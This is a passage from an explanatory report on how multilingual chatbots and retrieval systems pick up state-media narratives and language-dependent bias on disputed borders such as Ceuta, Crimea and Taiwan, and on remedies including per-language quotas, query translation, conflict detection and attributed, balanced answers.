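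The experiment also imposes the regional skew that earlier studies tried to detect. Its index contains only state media, and the single-country settings exclude every other country's outlets. It therefore shows how much one-sided evidence can change a model's answers, but not how often a real search returns such evidence. Even in Uyghur, more than four-fifths of web pages come from sources other than state media. The four models date from 2024. Li and colleagues kept them to make the results comparable with their Wikipedia study, and left tests of newer models to later work.

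### What live chatbots find in Russian

Audits of current chatbots give a better idea of how often state media turn up, though under much less controlled conditions. In September 2026, Policy Genome, which audits AI answers on elections, wars and foreign influence, asked seven models the same questions in several languages. Its *Narrative Monitor* compares the search results saved with each Russian answer to those saved with the same model's English answer in the same round. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and none of the 98 English ones.

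| Question | Russian answers with such sources |
|---|---|
| Is Marine Le Pen's party pro-Russian? | 5 |
| Did Armenia's 2026 election deny voters a real choice? | 3 |
| Does Le Pen promise an EU referendum? | 3 |
| Why did Romania annul its election? | 2 |
| Is Russia interfering in France's elections? | 1 |

Mistral's model accounts for seven of the 14 cases, Qwen and Claude for three each, and DeepSeek for one. The GPT, Gemini and Grok models had none. The 14% figure comes from only five questions, each asked in up to three rounds, so it is rough and does not apply to Russian searches in general. All five also concern subjects that interest the Russian government, so its media were likely to have covered them.

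These are lists of links that a search returned, and they don't prove that the model read or relied on any of them. Some lists are incomplete, so the true number may be higher. Policy Genome describes one case in which a Russian search on the Armenian election gave Mistral an article from fondsk.ru, a site under EU sanctions, and the answer followed it. In the other cases, a model could have used a state news agency for a harmless fact such as the date of a court ruling.

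The zero for English is more surprising, because Russia's state media publish a great deal in English. Their articles probably face more competition in English, or the search services may filter them out. Either way, ordinary English searches seem to return these articles less often than the retrieval experiment might suggest.

EU sanctions don't completely prevent chatbots from retrieving content from these outlets. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned Russian outlets, and three produced full summaries with links and quotations (Euronews, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). This shows that these chatbots can reach the sites when a user asks for them by name, but not whether they would retrieve them in answer to a neutral question.

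### False claims in Mandarin and English

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested 11 chatbots in July 2026 on ten false claims that favour China. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers to ordinary questions in Mandarin and 24% in English. Half of these questions were neutral, and half assumed that the claim was true.

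When asked a neutral question in English about whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of such a petition. When asked in Mandarin, it said that the petition was real and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Chinese-language sites of Russia's Sputnik appeared nine times in the Mandarin answers, while no English answer cited any Sputnik site.

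The overall difference is about 20 answers out of 220 in each language, and the answers all concern the same ten claims. The results for individual chatbots are even weaker evidence, because each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language. Meta AI's increase from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin is an increase from two answers to five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. The versions tested also differ in age, and include both Gemini 2.0 and ChatGPT-5.5.

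Results by subject give a more mixed picture of the language effect:

| Subject of the false claims | English | Mandarin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% | 5 points |
| The West | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

Chatbots repeated claims about Taiwan more often in both languages, but the gap between the languages was smaller. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media give little coverage to local news in Taiwan, so Chinese state media dominate the sources. That would explain both the higher rate and the smaller gap, since asking in English helps less if reliable reports are scarce in English as well.

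A month later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported more favourable results. NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions in English about false Chinese, Russian and Iranian claims, and the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

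The two tests agree quite closely for English. The chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated false claims in 24% of English answers, and those NPR tested failed to clearly debunk false claims in about 25%. NPR used a stricter standard, since it counted an answer as a failure if it opened by accepting the false premise, even if it reached the right conclusion. NPR's verdict is more positive mainly because it compared the chatbots with traditional search engines, which failed more often. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the claim uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines.

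NPR also found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state media about as often as ordinary search results did. For Claude, state-aligned sources were more common in answers that failed to debunk a claim. These sources may have misled Claude, but they may also be common on subjects that few reliable outlets cover.

Searching in several languages can help with this problem. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. The chatbot found the debunking and summarised it in English.

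### Separating retrieval from training data

A chatbot that repeats a state's account may have taken it from a page it just retrieved or from its training data. NewsGuard attributes the gap between Mandarin and English to the sources and systems that chatbots rely on, but its test can't show whether retrieval or training matters more. The WorldStateMedia experiment isolates the effect of retrieval by keeping the models the same and changing only the articles. Waight and colleagues ask questions without supplying any documents, which isolates the effect of training.

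In their main experiment, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model whose original training data contained very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects, or a sample of ordinary web pages. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer from the further-trained models was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

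After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model's answer described China as an autocratic country, but after 64,000 scripted articles the answer denied this and described China as a democracy. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so, which means that part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general and the scripted news adds to it.

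The size of this effect may not carry over to commercial models. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues caution that recently added documents influence a model more, and the scripted news was added last. Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They gave GPT and Claude models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed 3% to 10% of them almost word for word. The models did this at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

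They also asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators compared the answers in translation, without knowing which language each came from. The annotators picked the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. With a language model as the judge, the same tendency appeared in GPT-4o (84.0%) and Claude Opus (88.2%).

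A wider comparison covered 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the world's speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, relative to the answers in English. The developers have since retired the models in the paper, but the pattern remains in current ones. Messing, a co-author, repeated the comparison with 38 countries and reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. He also found that newer models complete the state media phrases much more often.

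Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the results of each of their studies could have other explanations. For instance, a country with little press freedom may also have a public that writes more favourably about its government. Whatever the explanation, these differences between languages arose without retrieval, as did the differences on territorial disputes.

In Policy Genome's audit, Qwen3.7 Plus without web search correctly said in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian in two of three test rounds. Asked whether Le Pen's party is pro-Russian, Grok 4.6 began its answer with "yes" in Ukrainian and "no" in French in all three rounds without search, so different search results can't have caused the disagreement there. Grok gave the same opposing answers in both rounds with search.

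A developer's rules can also affect the answers. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. In an earlier test of five Chinese models, NewsGuard found almost the same behaviour in English and Mandarin, which suggests that the cause is the models' design rather than the sources available in each language.

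The method that Waight and colleagues used for the 37 countries doesn't work for Ceuta, because no single country has 70% of the world's Spanish or Arabic speakers. Many governments publish state media in Arabic. Qatar's outlets have about 19 times as many non-English pages in WorldStateMedia as Morocco's, so a chatbot that answers a question about Ceuta in Arabic may be relying on Al Jazeera.

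## Balancing sources by language and reporting disagreement

A system can present both sides of a dispute even if its retriever is biased. Its builders can control how many passages come from each language and have the generator report disagreements among its sources. Neither step requires retraining the retriever, and most versions work without a list of correct answers. Wang and colleagues needed such a list to train the LAURA reranker, and *Where's Waldo?* needed one to fine-tune its generators.

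### Three ways to fill ten places

In the Velm example, Ostria governs an invented island that Karland also claims. Someone asks in Ostrian which country has the better claim, and the system has room for ten of the twenty passages below. Overall rank selects the ten highest-scoring passages. Equal shares selects the three highest-scoring passages in each language and gives the tenth place to the highest-scoring one left over. The last column does the same but rejects any passage that scores below 0.60 and gives its place to the highest-scoring one left over.

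| Language | Subject of the passage | Score | Overall rank | Equal shares | Equal shares, minimum 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrian | Ostria's case from the treaty of 1890 | 0.82 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Ostrian | How Ostria governs the island | 0.80 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| English | Overview of both claims | 0.79 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Ostrian | The Ostrian settlers | 0.77 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Ostrian | The vote of 1951, which Ostria won | 0.75 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
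| Ostrian | Ostrian historians' doubts about the treaty | 0.73 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| English | Positions of other governments | 0.72 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Ostrian | The island's seat in parliament | 0.71 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Ostrian | The governor's house | 0.70 | ✓ | | |
| English | The naval clash of 1974 | 0.69 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Karlandic | Karland's case from earlier settlement | 0.68 | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Ostrian | Stamps and coins | 0.66 | | | |
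| English | Fishing grounds | 0.64 | | | |
| Ostrian | The football club | 0.61 | | | |
| Karlandic | Ferry services | 0.58 | | ✓ | |
| Karlandic | Karlanders barred from the vote of 1951 | 0.57 | | ✓ | |
| English | Climate | 0.55 | | | |
| Ostrian | Bus routes | 0.53 | | | |
| Karlandic | Seabirds | 0.50 | | | |
| English | The lighthouse | 0.47 | | | |

Selecting passages by overall rank yields seven in Ostrian, three in English and none in Karlandic. The passage presenting Karland's own case scores 0.01 below the cutoff, so the generator's only source for that case is the English overview.

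Giving each language an equal share of the sources adds Karland's case and the passage on who could vote in 1951, which changes how Ostria's victory looks. It also adds material on the ferries and removes the Ostrian historians' doubts about the treaty, which may be the best evidence in the list against Ostria's claim.

With the minimum score, the selection differs from overall rank by a single passage, with the one on Karland's case replacing the one on the governor's house. This improves the selection with very little change, but it leaves out the passage on the barred voters. If the retriever adds 0.05 to passages in the language of the question, that passage would have scored 0.62 for the same question in Karlandic and met the minimum. A single minimum for all languages therefore reintroduces the retriever's bias. Builders could set a separate minimum for each language, based on what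 relevant passages in that language usually score.

### Equal shares in Arabic and English

In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz and colleagues tested retrieving equal shares from each language, using two United Arab Emirates government websites that publish the same content in Arabic and English. One covers 390 laws and the other gives travel information. The researchers kept one randomly chosen language version of each document, so every answer exists in only one language and neither language has better coverage. They generated about 3,600 questions, half in each language. Their retriever returns 20 passages, a reranker keeps five, and Qwen2.5 14B writes the answer.

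With the usual single ranking, these are the shares of legal questions for which the 20 passages included one with the answer:

| Question | Law | bge-m3 | multilingual-e5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 88% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 51% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 41% |
| English | English | 86% | 88% |

The researchers then restricted each search to the language of the right document, which a real system wouldn't know in advance. Success rates became nearly the same for all four combinations. So both retrievers can match an English question to an Arabic law when they search only Arabic passages, but they fail when they have to rank Arabic and English passages in one list.

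Retrieving equal shares, such as the ten best Arabic passages and the ten best English ones, avoids comparing passages across languages. This improved overall retrieval by around 3–5% with bge-m3 and about 20% with multilingual-e5-large, and it did not significantly harm retrieval when the question and the document were in the same language. It leaves out passages ranked eleventh to twentieth within their own language, but few answers were in those passages.

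Better retrieval should also improve answers. With multilingual-e5-large, the system answered 79% of legal questions correctly when the retriever had found a relevant passage and 9% when it hadn't. Raising the retrieval success rate by ten percentage points would therefore raise accuracy by about seven points, if the newly found passages are as useful as the others.

That 9% is well below the 27% that the generator scored on legal questions with no passages. Some of the difference may come from harder questions, and some from the prompt, which told the model to draw additional information only from the passages. Still, the result suggests that filling a language's quota with irrelevant passages could be worse than leaving its places empty.

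The test also suits equal shares unusually well because its collection was half Arabic and half English. Amiraz and colleagues leave uneven collections and more than two languages as an open problem. A system that searches 13 editions and keeps five passages can represent at most five editions. It could limit the quota to the claimants' languages, but it would first have to recognise that a question concerns a dispute and identify the claimants. The BordIRLines collection has only eight Tigrinya paragraphs, so no quota could produce much Tigrinya evidence from it.

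Each legal question had one right document, so it didn't matter that the reranker could pick all five final passages from one language. For a question about a dispute, such as the one over Ceuta, the reranker could undo the balance that the retriever had achieved. A quota meant to represent both sides therefore has to apply to the passages that the generator receives.

### One language, many countries

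Even a quota on the final passages balances only languages. The Arabic passages on Ceuta could all be Qatari reporting, and the Spanish ones could all come from Mexico. Argentina and Chile have an unsettled stretch of border in the Patagonian ice, and both write about it in Spanish, so equal shares by language would not balance their accounts. A passage's language can also be a poor guide to its position. Li and colleagues retrieved a Russian passage reporting that other countries reject the annexation of Crimea, and most of the Russian passages that a user might expect to support Russia could be similar.

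Sorting sources by the publisher's country would help with news but not with Wikipedia, whose editors can live anywhere. Builders really want to sort by viewpoint, but that is the hardest to automate, as the unreliable BordIRLines labels showed.

So retrieving an equal share of sources in each language is best seen as a way to widen the search. It makes Karland's case more likely to reach the generator, but counting languages can't confirm that it did.

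### Equal places for unequal claims

Giving each language an equal share of the evidence can also make a weak claim look better supported than it is. A system that reserved half its evidence for Mandarin passages could fill that half with a false story, such as the one about a Taiwanese petition to impeach the president.

One reply is to give stronger sources more places. If source group $j$ has weight $w_j$ and there are $N$ places, its share is

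$$n_j=N\,\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Someone then has to set the weights. Suppose a builder gives outlets that State Media Monitor labels "controlled" a weight of 0.5 and independent ones 1. If the Spanish and Moroccan broadcasters in a search on Ceuta are all controlled, each side gets five of the ten places. When State Media Monitor moved Spain's RTVE to the independent group, a search that relied on RTVE for the Spanish side would have given Spain about seven places and Morocco three, without any change in Ceuta itself and without users knowing.

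Counting how many sources agree isn't a safe substitute, because copies of the same report look like independent confirmation. Waight and colleagues found that most copies of Chinese state news appeared outside known government and news sites.

It is better to deal with unequal support in the answer itself than through hidden weights, which let the reader see only the result. The system can retrieve evidence for each claim and then report who accepts it. On Crimea, an answer can give Russia's position and add that most countries regard the peninsula as Ukrainian. The reader can then object to the claim or to the account of who accepts it. Reporting who accepts a claim doesn't work for the Taiwanese petition, because whether a petition exists is a question of fact. There the system should check the claim and reject it, however many passages repeat it.

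### Translating the question or the passages

The published version of *The Cross-Lingual Cost* proposes a second remedy, translating the question, and reports substantial improvements from both.

Translating the question can cancel a preference for the language it was asked in. In the invented Ceuta example from the beginning, if the system translates the question into Spanish, Arabic and English and compares each passage with the version in the passage's language, all nine passages gain the 0.05 bonus. The three highest scores are then 0.790 for an English passage, 0.785 for an Arabic one and 0.780 for a Spanish one. The system thus ranks the passages in the same order as on relevance alone, without a quota.

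Unlike equal shares, this lets the mix of languages depend on where the relevant passages are. But it works less well the more the bonuses differ between languages. Qwen3-Embedding-8B preferred the version of a passage in the question's language far more often for Greek questions than for English ones, so searching with translated questions would probably still favour Greek passages.

Translating every question only into English has nearly the opposite effect, because English queries favor English passages. DELTA, the method in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, combines English and the original language in one query, so it leaves out the language of any other claimant.

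A translator also has to choose names. An English question about the Falkland Islands becomes a Spanish one about the Malvinas, Argentina's name for them. This probably helps the search, since it finds what Argentines have written, but the system shouldn't use that name in its English answer without comment.

Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025), in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, translate the passages instead. Their method, CrossRAG, searches all languages at once and then translates the results into English with an external tool. They report more accurate answers on three sets of open-domain questions, with little extra computation. One problem it addresses is that a generator given passages in several languages sometimes replies in the wrong one.

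Park and Lee's results seem to contradict this, since Aya Expanse answered Korean questions slightly worse from English translations than from mixed passages. The reason may be that Ranaldi's method, according to Amiraz and colleagues, also translates the final answer, whereas Aya had to write Korean from English text. Amiraz and colleagues also cite work by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which translation failed when a medium-sized language model did the translating.

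Translating all retrieved passages into one language might weaken the generator's preference for the language of the question, though it can't restore a passage that the retriever missed. A good test would be to translate both conflicting WALDO articles into English, ask the question in Korean and in English, and see whether the 56-point gap remains. Translation also removes a clue to where a passage came from, so the system should label each passage with its original language and publisher. Otherwise, the generator could merge a Moroccan minister's "occupied cities" and a Spanish statute into one misleading paragraph.

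### Combining passages across languages

Balancing the passages by language makes generation harder, because the evidence needed for an answer may now be split between languages. *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem, built from recent news articles. Its questions are in German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, and answering them requires reasoning over the articles, not just copying a phrase. In one setting, all the articles are in English. In the other, the useful articles and the distracting ones each include some in English and some in the language of the question.

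All five models had trouble replying in the right language when the articles were only in English. When the articles were in two languages, Liu and colleagues found that the main difficulty was reasoning over information from both, more than writing in a language other than English. For example, a user might ask which of two ministers resigned first when a Spanish article gives one date and an English article gives the other. A model can understand both articles and still fail to compare the dates.

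These models date from 2025 or earlier. In WALDO, newer ones such as GPT-5.5 found a single missing fact almost equally well in either language, so reading across languages has improved. But no WALDO task requires a model to combine facts from two articles, as it must when describing a dispute.

Qi and Chen (2026) argue in *CroSearch-R1* that simply joining passages from several languages may not help, because the passages differ too much. Their system learns to search in several rounds and to supplement its evidence with passages from other languages. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) also train a model to write its own searches, so that it can adapt its strategy to questions in different languages. *Where's Waldo?* classifies this work as language-controlled retrieval. Unlike a fixed quota, this approach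 lets a system search widely for a question about a border and narrowly for one about a local bus route.

Both systems leave the retriever alone but use reinforcement learning to train the model that operates it. *CroSearch-R1* uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which a model attempts the same question several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the others. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the usual measure of its success is

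$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Qi and Chen report better answers with multilingual collections, but on a disputed question this kind of training could teach a model to ignore one side's sources. Suppose the reward is 1 for matching the reference answer "Spain" and 0 otherwise. Two attempts search Spanish sources and answer "Spain", and two search Arabic sources and answer "Morocco". The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so after normalization the Spanish searches score +1 and the Arabic ones −1, which teaches the model to stop searching Arabic sources. A reward for finding relevant evidence from every claimant would avoid this, but it would bring back the problem of labelling viewpoints.

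### Showing readers where editions differ

Balanced retrieval is of little use if the generator then presents only one of the conflicting accounts. Designers of reading tools faced a similar problem long before language models, and they chose to show the differences and let readers judge.

*Omnipedia* (Bao, Hecht and colleagues, 2012) presents a system that compares up to 25 language editions of Wikipedia at once, whereas Manypedia compares two. It highlights what the editions share and what only one of them has. In a demonstration on Northwestern University's Omnipedia site, a user looks up "conspiracy theory" and sees small circles for the people, things and ideas that only one edition mentions. Every edition has some. For example, only the Hebrew articles mention a Middle Eastern conspiracy theory about Microsoft Windows, and clicking its circle shows a translation of the passage. The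 other end of the display shows the subjects that nearly all editions mention.

Comparing the subjects that articles mention is a good way to find omissions, which are the hardest differences for a reader to notice. It is less suited to finding contradictions. Two articles on Ceuta could both mention Spain, Morocco and the conquest of 1415 but disagree about what each means, and the comparison would still show agreement.

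*WikiGap*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, applies the idea to a single article. It marks places in the text of English Wikipedia where other language editions have more information, and shows the additional facts in a side panel. Readers don't have to know in advance that something is missing, as they would with a system that only answers the questions they ask.

### Detecting a disagreement

A question-answering system has to determine whether there is a disagreement worth reporting, and the right response depends on why the sources differ. If one language edition has last year's population figure and another has a newer one, the system should give the newer figure. If one edition contains an error, the system should give the correct fact. It should present both accounts only when informed people still disagree.

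*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents CONFLICTS, a dataset for studying how language models that use a search engine detect and handle sources that disagree. Human annotators helped build the dataset.

Missed contradictions and false alarms are both harmful. Suppose a system detects 74% of contradictions, as Qwen2.5-7B did in *X-MADAM-RAG*, and gets 1,000 questions, 50 of which have contradictory sources. It flags 37 of those 50 and misses 13. If it also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 950, that adds 95 warnings, so only 28% of its warnings are genuine and users would soon learn to ignore them.

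The 10% is an assumption, and a larger model should do better on both measures. But Palta and colleagues found few outright contradictions in the passages they checked, so false warnings could easily outnumber correct ones on ordinary questions. A system could look for conflicts mainly on subjects where they are common, such as borders and wars. It could also require the generator to quote the two conflicting statements before issuing a warning, so that a second model or the reader could check them.

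### An answer that attributes each claim

For Ceuta, an answer that reports the dispute could be quite short:

> Spain governs Ceuta, and Morocco also claims it. Spain bases its claim on conquest, long possession and the wish of most residents to remain Spanish. Morocco argues that the United Nations principles of decolonisation apply to the city. In August 2026 a Moroccan minister raised the issue of "occupied cities" again, and Spain refused to discuss sovereignty.

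The answer first states as fact who governs the city, because neither country disputes it. It then attributes each argument to Spain or Morocco rather than to "Spanish sources" or "Arabic sources", so it doesn't treat everyone who writes in Arabic as a supporter of Morocco. A working system would also link each sentence to the passage it came from, because the party that makes a claim is often not the source that reports it, and a Spanish article's summary of Morocco's case may leave out its strongest argument.

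This answer could be the same in every language, apart from translation. It would meet the aim of the consistency score without leaving out either side, although a multiple-choice benchmark could not score it.

Reporting the disagreement makes the answer take longer to read. The 57-word answer about Ceuta takes about 14 seconds at 240 words a minute, and someone filling in a form may need only the name of the governing country. A system could show only the first sentence, which takes two seconds to read, and let the user open the rest. That sentence must mention Morocco's claim, however, because a reader who sees only "Spain governs Ceuta" has no reason to look further.

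Longer disputes need more than four sentences, but a better method can include more of the evidence at the same length. *MODS* (Balepur et al., 2025) treats each document as a speaker on a panel, with a moderator that combines the speakers' contributions into a summary. The paper compares this method with others on ConflictingQA, a set of debatable questions. All the summaries compared below had about nine sentences in three paragraphs. Coverage measures how many of the documents a summary cites, and a lower imbalance score means its citations are spread more evenly between the positions.

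| Method | Coverage, whole summary | Imbalance, whole summary | Coverage, single paragraph | Imbalance, single paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MODS*, topic by topic | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.61 | 0.165 |
| Hierarchical | 0.82 | 0.096 | 0.37 | 0.314 |
| Retrieval from all documents | 0.66 | 0.166 | 0.33 | 0.330 |
| Long context | 0.52 | 0.205 | 0.26 | 0.382 |

The long-context method cited only about half the documents available to it, so a generator given balanced passages may not use them all.

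The hierarchical method was as balanced as *MODS* over the whole summary but nearly twice as unbalanced within a paragraph. It presumably gave one side's case in one paragraph and the other side's in the next. Someone who read only the first paragraph would then get a one-sided account, even though the summary scores well for balance. Arranging the answer by topic, with both positions on each, is safer for readers who stop early.

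For all four methods, 96% to 99% of citations were accurate, so the extra coverage of *MODS* didn't come from careless attribution. But a summary with accurate citations and even coverage can still create false balance. If half the documents on a question repeat a baseless claim, a summary that represents them evenly will give that claim half the space, even if every citation is correct.
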